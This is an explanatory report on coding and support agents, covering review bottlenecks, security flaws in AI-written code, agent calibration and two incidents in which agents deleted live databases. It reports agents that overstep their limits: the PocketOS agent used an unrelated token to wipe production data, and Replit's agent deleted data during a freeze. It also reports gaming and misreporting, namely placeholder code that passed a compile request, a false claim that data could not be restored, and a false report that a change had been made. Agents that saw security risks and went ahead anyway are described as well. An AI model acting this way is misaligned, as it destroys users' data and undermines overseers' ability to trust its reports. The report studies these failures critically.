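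Speeding up one step can delay each piece of work. If a developer takes two days to write a change and it then waits seven days for review, it arrives after nine days. If an agent halves the writing time but reviews lengthen to ten and a half days, as they did in Chen and Stratton's firms, the change arrives after eleven and a half days. The developer can do other things in the meantime, but whoever asked for the change waits longer.

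### Half a million lines in 11 days

Coding agents can save developers a great deal of time when the rest of the process is already in place. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

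Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code into the new code, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two more copies checked each change, seeing only the change itself, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong.

The main check on the output was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in a third language, so the same tests could run against both versions. Sumner merged the new version only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on all six platforms. He also read much of the code himself, next to the original.

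Sumner still had to step in. When he asked for all the parts to compile, agents put empty placeholders in place of some functions that wouldn't compile, which met the request as worded but defeated its purpose. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds. The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 things that the rewrite broke, all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, a line looked the same in both languages, but the Rust compiler dropped it only from the version meant for users, so the fault didn't show up in the version developers used for testing.

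This is Sumner's own account, and he has a stake in it because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Nobody timed three engineers doing the same job, and he writes that the realistic alternative was not doing it at all. The 11 days cover only the work until the code joined the main project. Eight weeks later the new version was still a preview, and his team had put it through 11 rounds of security review. Willison (2026) offers some outside confirmation that the result works, having found in July that the copy of Claude Code on his own computer was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

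### Which tasks gain most

The port had two advantages that few programming tasks share. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and a machine could check most of the result. Agents should save time for the same reasons when they update old code to work with a newer version of a component, or fix a fault that a test reproduces. Bun is a large, mature program, like the projects in METR's first experiment, so size alone doesn't stop agents from helping. But Sumner used a model more than a year newer than the early-2025 tools, which must explain some of the difference.

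Agents also seem to help more when the developer knows less. The developers in METR's study lost the most time on the issues they knew best, and on GitHub the less active developers gained more. An expert who could make a small change in ten minutes may need longer to explain it to an agent and correct the result, while a newcomer without an agent might spend the morning finding the right file.

Deciding what to build still takes a person's time, and faster coding may make poor decisions more common. A team that can build a feature in an afternoon has less reason to ask whether anyone wants it. The new apps that hardly anyone uses are consistent with that. Even in the Bun port, where the program's purpose was settled, Sumner himself made the two choices he considered big. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code close to the old so that his team could still maintain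 it.

Tests can show that new code works, but a reviewer also has to judge whether it duplicates existing code or will make later changes harder. Developers in METR's second experiment said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, which a measure of time alone misses. Demirer and colleagues expect more of the gain to reach users if agents produce code that needs less review. Until then, a team can avoid the wait by skipping review, but it risks missing problems that its tests don't catch.

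## What goes wrong when no one reads the code?

Many of the problems that tests miss are security flaws, because a program with a security flaw usually still does everything its users ask of it. Researchers who examined programs that agents had written with little or no human review found such flaws in most of them. Companies that do review their code are reading less of it, since agents write faster than people can check. At one company that doubled its output, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. It isn't clear whether the software got worse, partly because the usual measures of quality would miss many of these flaws.

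### Vibe coding and supervised coding

Vibe coding, in the strict sense, is making software by describing it to a coding agent and accepting the code without reading it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in early 2025, and many people now use it more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found that the sources differ on how much checking the practice involves. Only the strict sense distinguishes vibe coding from supervised use of an agent, in which the developer also gives instructions in ordinary language but reads the code.

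Experienced developers seem to mostly supervise their agents. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025. Nine, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. The other four had unfamiliar tasks. Three of them let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they checked what the program did and rejected some of the agent's choices, such as installing extra components. The fourth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

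The sample is small and was recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts, and people probably review more carefully when someone is watching. It's also a little worrying that the developers read less when they knew less about the task, since a vibe coder who can't program is always in that position.

Twenty sources in the literature review explain when to avoid vibe coding. They advise caution with software that is in live use, could endanger people, or has to be secure. None of them tested this advice, though it seems sensible. The sources recommend safeguards far more often than they evaluate them, with an evaluation in only 38 of 272 mentions. Sixteen of those evaluations found a clear benefit. Four found that the safeguard failed, and all four concerned automated tests and checks. In one, the code passed its tests but still had security problems.

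### Why working code can be unsafe

Suppose Maria teaches pottery and asks an agent for a website where her students can see their invoices. She tests it by logging in as a student and clicking "My invoices". Invoice 1042 appears, at a web address ending in 1042. An automated test that did the same would pass.

The program finds invoice 1042 and displays it without checking whether it belongs to the student who is logged in. A student who changes the end of the web address to 1043 sees someone else's name and bill. Maria could discover the missing permission check by reading the code, or by logging in as one student and trying to open another student's invoice, but she has no particular reason to do either.

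Security depends on a program refusing certain requests, but tests mostly check that it does what it should. People rarely specify those refusals when they ask for software. Maria asked for a site where students can see their invoices, and she would have thought it obvious that nobody else should see them. An agent has to infer this, which takes the same kind of judgement as interpreting any vague request.

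### Features that people once got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested this judgement with 186 tasks based on real security flaws. They began with more than 20,000 past fixes for security flaws in open-source software and kept the Python fixes that came with new tests. For each fix, they returned to the version of the project before it and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security. The agent under test then had to write the feature back into the project, which had 236,000 lines of code on average.

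The project's older tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the fix checked whether the code had the old flaw. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the security tests by hand and revised those that a safe solution could fail just because it was written differently.

The study tested four models with three agent programs. The table shows the results for SWE-agent, which had the highest single score both for solutions that worked and for those that were also secure. Another program, OpenHands, produced more working solutions than SWE-agent with every model except Claude 4 Sonnet.

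| Model | Solutions that worked | Solutions that worked and were secure | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 36% |

Claude 4 Sonnet produced 106 working solutions, but only 22 were secure, so someone who accepted every working solution would have added 84 insecure features. Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about the same share of its working solutions were secure.

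Some of the flaws were subtle. One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The safe version does the work of a check even if an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in that case, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. Ordinary login tests would not reveal this.

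The benchmark shows that agents often repeat people's mistakes in code that otherwise works, but it can't show whether agents write less secure code than people. Every task comes from a feature that a human programmer got wrong, so the original programmers would score zero on security. For the same reason, the finding that 79% of Claude's working solutions were insecure can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes on ordinary requests.

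All the agents had received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet more specific help.

| Instruction | Solutions that worked | Solutions that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| First choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid this particular type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

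Even when the instructions named the type of weakness, the agent produced only 28 secure solutions, up from 22, and the difference could be due to chance. When the agent had to choose weaknesses from the list, it picked about seven per task, though there was usually only one, and still often missed the right one. Some solutions that had been secure also stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and neglected the rest of the task.

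All four models date from 2025, so these scores don't describe the agents that people use now.

### Applications that are already online

The benchmark tested single features in large programs that people had written. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined whole applications that agents had built from scratch. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, and kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They then randomly chose 200 of the 984 web applications open to the public.

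AI auditors searched the code of each of the 200 applications four times, using two different agents and two sets of security instructions. Another agent tried to confirm each suspected flaw, for example by harmlessly probing the live site. Two of the researchers then had to agree that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated two-thirds of them high or critical. They found at least one flaw in 182 applications (91%), and the median among those was six.

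The largest group of flaws, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which includes missing permission checks like the one on Maria's site. In one application, the agent left a note in the login code to add password checking later and "for now, just log them in". Nobody went back to it before the application went online. In another, the agent protected the new parts of a program with a key but left 11 older parts open. Of all the flaws, 55% broke a security rule that wasn't in the request, such as the rule to scramble passwords before storing them.

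Deng and colleagues didn't examine comparable applications written by people, and small amateur websites might have done just as badly. They also inferred vibe coding from how much of the code AI had written, which doesn't show that nobody read it. But careful reading seems unlikely in most cases, since their median project had over 8,000 lines of code and took about eight days from its first saved change to its last.

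### Asking for safer code

Deng and colleagues also tested whether newer models and better requests would have prevented the flaws. They selected 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline was a short request to GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models released in 2026. Every other setting changed one thing from the baseline, and the agent attempted each task three times per setting.

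| Setting | Attempts in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 26% |
| Weaker model | 40% |
| Stronger model | 26% |
| Request for well-structured code | 23% |
| Request to review its own changes | 24% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 11% |
| Extra security instructions built into the agent | 12% |
| Detailed technical request | 46% |

Telling the agent that the code had to be ready for production more than halved the rate, and doing so takes a vibe coder almost no effort. Using a stronger model than the baseline made no difference. The detailed request gave the worst results, and Deng and colleagues think this is because the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgement. The details may also have carried over parts of the original unsafe design.

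The baseline's 26% can't be compared with the benchmark's results, because the tasks differ and Deng and colleagues checked each attempt for only one known flaw, so an attempt that avoided that flaw may have had others. No setting prevented every flaw.

In 90 of the 434 attempts in which the flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. These notes are of little use to people who don't read the code, and those who see the warning may not understand how serious it is.

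### A company that doubled its output

Code review took longer at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, and it can also become less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

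The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and continued to grow with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The average gain was 14% to 18% under two other methods, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

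There is little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The next table applies these shares to 1,000 pull requests in early 2025 and the corresponding 3,100 in the later period, so its numbers are approximate.

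| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a change, but this pattern suggests that reviewers had limited time for careful reading and had already used it up.

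Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the number of changes rather than special trust in AI. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

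### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

He et al. found no sign that quality fell as human review declined. Most pull requests still got merged, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But neither measure is good at detecting the problems that review should catch.

The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are as well as on how good the code is, so it would rise if they started approving everything unread. At this company it fell from 91% to 85%, a drop that He and colleagues consider small. The share of pull requests left unmerged therefore rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the unmerged pull requests may be abandoned experiments, which take little effort when an agent writes them.

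A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Maria's missing permission check wouldn't cause one, because her site appears to work. Developers who notice a fault may also prefer to fix it rather than revert the change, since agents make fixes quicker to write. At the April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes therefore made up a larger share of the work, but the records don't show whether they repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. That is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues couldn't check whether the fixes were to the same files as the AI-written change.

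The revert rate can also fall while developers revert changes more often. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, but pull requests grew faster, so the rate fell.

Some problems appear too late for this study to detect. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. In the literature review, 15 of 19 comparable findings on long-term maintainability were negative, though Siddeeq and colleagues rate this evidence as weak because two were positive.

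### Who reads AI-written changes in open-source projects

The company's developers were colleagues who worked on the same products. In open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, AI-assisted work seems to get much less attention than other work. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using pull requests submitted to the same projects over the same period. The table covers the pull requests that were merged, and its averages are calculated from the published figures.

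| Who wrote the pull request | Number merged | Nobody else reviewed or commented | Average comments | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, without AI | 140,042 | 20% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| A person, with AI | 19,263 | 79% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AI alone | 4,751 | 2% | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The gap between the first two rows was widest for people with no earlier code in the project. Their AI-assisted changes averaged 0.18 comments and took about four hours to merge, while their changes made without AI averaged three comments and took nearly four days.

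It would be odd for maintainers to accept strangers' code within hours and without comment, so some of these contributors probably weren't strangers. Gao and colleagues didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, and they measured earlier contributions only up to a project's first AI-assisted pull request. Some contributors may have been project members merging their own changes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may also have been easier, but they didn't compare the tasks. Maintainers can also read a change and merge it without comment, so 79% is only an upper limit on the share that no one but the author read. Even so, these explanations would have to be very common to account for the whole gap.

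By contrast, people almost always responded to the pull requests that AI submitted alone, and they rejected nearly half. They may look more closely when the author is obviously a machine, or they may have to step in because the AI's account can't merge its own work. If the first explanation is right, asking contributors to disclose their use of AI could lead to more careful review. Few projects do so. Only 19 of the 145 projects whose documents Gao and colleagues examined gave any guidance on using AI agents.

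### Whether automated reviewers can take over

Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests at the company that doubled its output, but that figure measures only how often the tools ran. He et al. don't report how many faults the tools caught or missed, and they note that research on such tools is only beginning.

The study of vibe-coded applications offers some indirect evidence. Its AI auditors found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure website for practising security testing, though the models may have seen many of those flaws in training. They were less precise on the 200 applications, where later checks confirmed 1,186 of the 2,125 distinct flaws they reported, or 56%. A developer working from the unchecked reports would have to dismiss about four false alarms for every five real flaws. The auditors also searched each application four times, which is far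 more thorough than a routine review.

The instructions given to a reviewer seem to matter a lot. Asking an agent to review its own changes reduced the rate at which flaws came back only from 26% to 24%, which could be chance, while detailed security instructions reduced it to 12%. When Sumner's agents moved Bun to another language, he similarly had to tell the reviewing copies of Claude to reject placeholder code.

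An automated reviewer could also block a change until someone deals with the risk, rather than leave a comment, as Deng and colleagues recommend. This might have stopped the 90 insecure attempts in which the agent had recognised the problem. The researchers found no explicit sign that the agent had recognised it in the other 344, so a reviewer using the same model might well miss those flaws too.

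The benchmark's flawed solutions would make a good test of these tools. A company could run its automated reviewer on the 84 solutions by Claude 4 Sonnet that worked but were insecure, and count how many it flagged. Running it on the 22 secure ones would show how often it raised false alarms. The flaws in the vibe-coded applications would be less suitable because AI auditors found them, so the test would leave out any that such tools tend to miss.

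## Do agents know when to stop and ask?

Agents are often poor at judging whether to act, ask or hand a case to a person. They ask too much or too little, their confidence only weakly predicts which of their results are wrong, and they tend to continue after finding a reason to stop. In a study by Deng and colleagues, for example, agents rebuilding features sometimes recognised a security risk in their own code and went ahead anyway. Most agents are better at keeping to a clear rule when a customer argues.

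Suppose a shop's AI agent can ask a supervisor a question, which costs £2 in staff time and always settles the matter, and a mistaken refund costs £60. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 30, because a thirtieth of £60 is £2. If the action could destroy data worth £200,000, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. To follow this rule, an agent has to notice that it could be wrong, estimate how likely that is, and know how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

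### Incomplete requests

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and context together don't settle what the person wants done. For example, "Cancel my order" is underspecified when the customer has two orders rather than one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways research agents respond to such requests: they ask, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the ambiguity. Stating an assumption works well in a report, because the reader can object and get another version, but it is of little use if the agent has already sent money based on that assumption.

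Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that language models often settle on one reading of a request without asking. Prompting them to ask didn't solve the problem, because they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn both when to ask and what to ask. Their training method rewards a question if the user's reply makes the right answer more likely.

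*LHAW* (2026) gives agents incomplete versions of long tasks, with a simulated user who can supply what the original request contained. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all the models, agents asked too little in 26% of such trials and in 48% of those that ended in failure. A language model did the labelling, so these figures are rough, and harder tasks may have caused both the poor questions and the failures. But the agents generally did worse than with the full request, even though the user would have given them the missing information if asked.

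*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete programming tasks, reports that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers fill the agent's input with irrelevant detail. In the case of Ana's late coat, it would have been worth her time to be asked whether she wanted a refund or a replacement, but not what colour the coat was.

### Confidence and accuracy

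Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then read each finished solution, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Solutions that were correct | Average estimate | Chance that a correct solution got a higher estimate than a wrong one |
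|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters most to a company that wants its agent to hand over doubtful cases. Its scores are close to the 50% a coin toss would get, so the estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. The company could correct for constant overconfidence by subtracting it from the estimates, but that wouldn't show which solutions were bad.

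An agent also needs to be able to tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, an ability researchers call discrimination. An agent that settles 70 of 100 cases correctly and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. But because its confidence is the same in every case, it doesn't help identify which 30 to pass on. Elastic's plan to let AI close only its most confident security cases depends on discrimination.

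Claude's confidence during a task was no better a guide to whether it would succeed. On average, it fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters. The drop was 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A company that called in a person whenever Claude's confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs at least as often as failed ones.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped. Under ordinary review, the models gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, this fell to 45%. For GPT, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. The other two models seemed to get better at spotting failures, but with 100 tasks that could be chance.

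Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the newer models' confidence matched their success rates much more closely. On customer service tasks, newer models were also generally better at discrimination, which means having more confidence in the tasks they got right than in those they got wrong. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones.

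A company doesn't have to rely on the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) had a separate, simple model examine the record of an agent's whole run. It predicted success better than the methods they compared it with on eight sets of tasks. They work at Salesforce, which sells agents, so an outside test would be useful.

### Reasons to stop

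An agent can find good evidence that it should stop and still carry on. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DMAIC-Bench* with 97 simulated industrial quality-control projects. An engineer who wants to know why a product's measurements vary has to check the measuring instrument first. If the instrument is unreliable, analysing the measurements is pointless, and the engineer should stop or do something else. Peng and colleagues built pairs of tasks that reached the same point with different data, so that the agent should continue in one and not in the other.

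Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, took the right step 92% of the time when they should have continued, but 19% of the time when they should not have. Many of the errors came from faulty or missing checks. In 272 decisions, however, the agent had correctly reported the result of the check, but it acted on that result in only 71.

The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports were more lenient, and estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course. Even by the experts' standard, agents did worse at stopping (50% right) than at continuing (75% right).

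One explanation is that agents treat finishing as the goal. Peng and colleagues tested this by telling them that a justified stop counted as completing the task. Astra's score on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its score on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models still scored below 50% on decisions to stop or change course, so this instruction alone doesn't fix the problem.

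How the task states its rules may matter more. On a smaller set of genetics tasks, where the instructions spelled out the checks and the consequences of failing them, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions. These tasks also differed in subject and structure, so the instructions may not fully explain the result. When Peng and colleagues left out the consequences, the models' first attempts were right in 17 of 24 cases, down from 20.

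### The same case eight times

An agent that usually decides well may still decide the same case differently on another attempt. In τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks from 2024, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The benchmark measures consistency by repeating each task and counting how often the agent succeeds every time.

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and the result of one run doesn't change the odds of another, its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance falls to 66% for four runs in a row and 43% for eight.

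This formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real results often differ from its predictions, and the next table shows how large the difference can be. All three agents in the table succeed in 90% of runs.

| How the agent reaches 90% | Share of tasks it gets right eight times out of eight |
|---|---|
| A 90% chance on every task | 43% |
| Half the tasks always right, the other half right 80% of the time | 58% |
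| Nine tasks in ten always right, the tenth always wrong | 90% |

The agent in the last row is much easier to manage, because a company can find the tenth task in testing and give it to people. A successful test of the agent in the first row shows little about what the next customer with the same problem will get.

In the original τ-bench results, the 2024 model GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 2% in all eight. A perfectly consistent agent with the same single-run score would have solved 61%.

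Newer models still vary from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency from 0 to 1. A task scored 1 if the agent solved it every time or never, 0.36 if it solved it four times, and 0.04 if it solved it three times. Scores were modest for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled tool failures well but were sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results.

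The customer service part of Rabanser and colleagues' study covers only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study also tested only models. Human staff are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would require giving them the same cases twice.

In more recent results from Peng and colleagues, agents followed the whole correct route in at least one of three attempts on 23–37% of the tasks and in all three on 10–29%, depending on the model.

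### Customers who insist

A customer who gets a refusal may ask again. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer asked a support agent to change the email address on an account. The policy allowed the change only if the system had confirmed the customer's identity. The customer then repeated the demand, claimed to be someone important, claimed that others agreed, or cited a source.

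Five of the seven models never broke the policy in 960 conversations each with customers who lacked valid verification, and they made the change for at least 98% of verified customers. Repeating the demand had no effect on any model in 1,260 conversations. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, gave in to 36% of customers who claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another 20% that it had made the change.

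These results are encouraging, but the rule was very clear. A line from the system showed whether the customer had passed the check, and for all but Ministral 8B the researchers kept only scenarios that the model handled correctly without pressure. Ana's case, where she missed qualifying for a refund by one day, would leave more room for argument. A real fraudster could also adapt to the agent's replies, unlike the scripted customer.

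The same models were much easier to sway on questions of fact. When a user wrongly disputed a correct answer, Llama 3.3 gave in at least 96% of the time, while the two GPT-6 models did so up to 25% of the time. Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to change an answer only for good reasons. With this instruction, Llama gave in to 11% of false claims of authority, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to change its answer, whether the user was right or wrong, and Ministral 3B's behaviour hardly changed.

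Pressure can also come from the task. In an example from *Agentic Pressure* (2026), an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it books a flight "as an exception". The agent could have told the traveller that the two requirements conflicted.

Rule violations that agents are pressured into may be harder to correct afterwards. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the model Kimi corrected 62% of its unprompted violations after a neutral follow-up, but 20% of those an employee had pushed it into by complaining about cost.

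### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post about 30 hours later, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane gives this account:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
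2. It met a credential mismatch, which means that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses.
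5. It used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

The deletion also removed the backups stored with the volume, so PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't find their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's own blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

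Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane writes that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* also dates it to 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

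The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The reply is weak evidence of the reason because a language model writes such an answer from the text it has at that moment, which includes the question and probably a record of its commands. The agent's admission that it ran the deletion unasked fits what Crane and Railway report. Its claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment may be true, but nobody can check it.

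The agent also wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given, which is an exaggeration. The deletion does seem to break one instruction it quoted, which was never to guess. It also quoted a ban on "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting storage breaks this rule only on a broad reading. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* left out the word "git", which makes the violation look more clear-cut than it was.

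### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent about a week building an application with Replit's agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live database. Fortune reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

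The deletion probably happened on 17 July. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes an 18 July post in which Lemkin wrote that it had happened "yesterday", although the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses the date of the post. Lemkin and the agent both reported the deletion, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it.

The agent's explanations are much less reliable. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A question like that invites a confession, whatever the cause. The agent replied, among other things, that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, a claim about a feeling that can't be checked.

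It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, which was false. He tried Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

### The agents' errors and the missing safeguards

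| | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's error | It deleted storage that it had no instruction to touch | It deleted live data during a freeze |
| Access that allowed it | A token that worked for the whole Railway account | The development agent could reach the live database |
| Ways to undo it | None that PocketOS could use itself | A rollback, which the agent wrongly ruled out |
| What the company changed | Railway now delays every deletion for 48 hours | Replit began separating development databases from live ones |

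Both agents should have stopped. Asking Crane about the credential mismatch would have taken him a minute or two. But if his token had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have rejected the command and the same bad decision would have done no harm.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. Crane also understood that the backups had been deleted, while Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate off-site copies and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests that Railway did have another copy, but Crane couldn't have known this during the 30 hours when the company couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

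Even a careful agent would have found it hard to tell whether the deletion was reversible. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The agent couldn't have inferred this difference from general programming knowledge, so it would have had to look it up or ask. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake and described a reversible deletion as permanent. Users therefore have reason to check an agent's answer about whether an action can be undone, ideally before it acts.

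## Which forms of human oversight catch mistakes?

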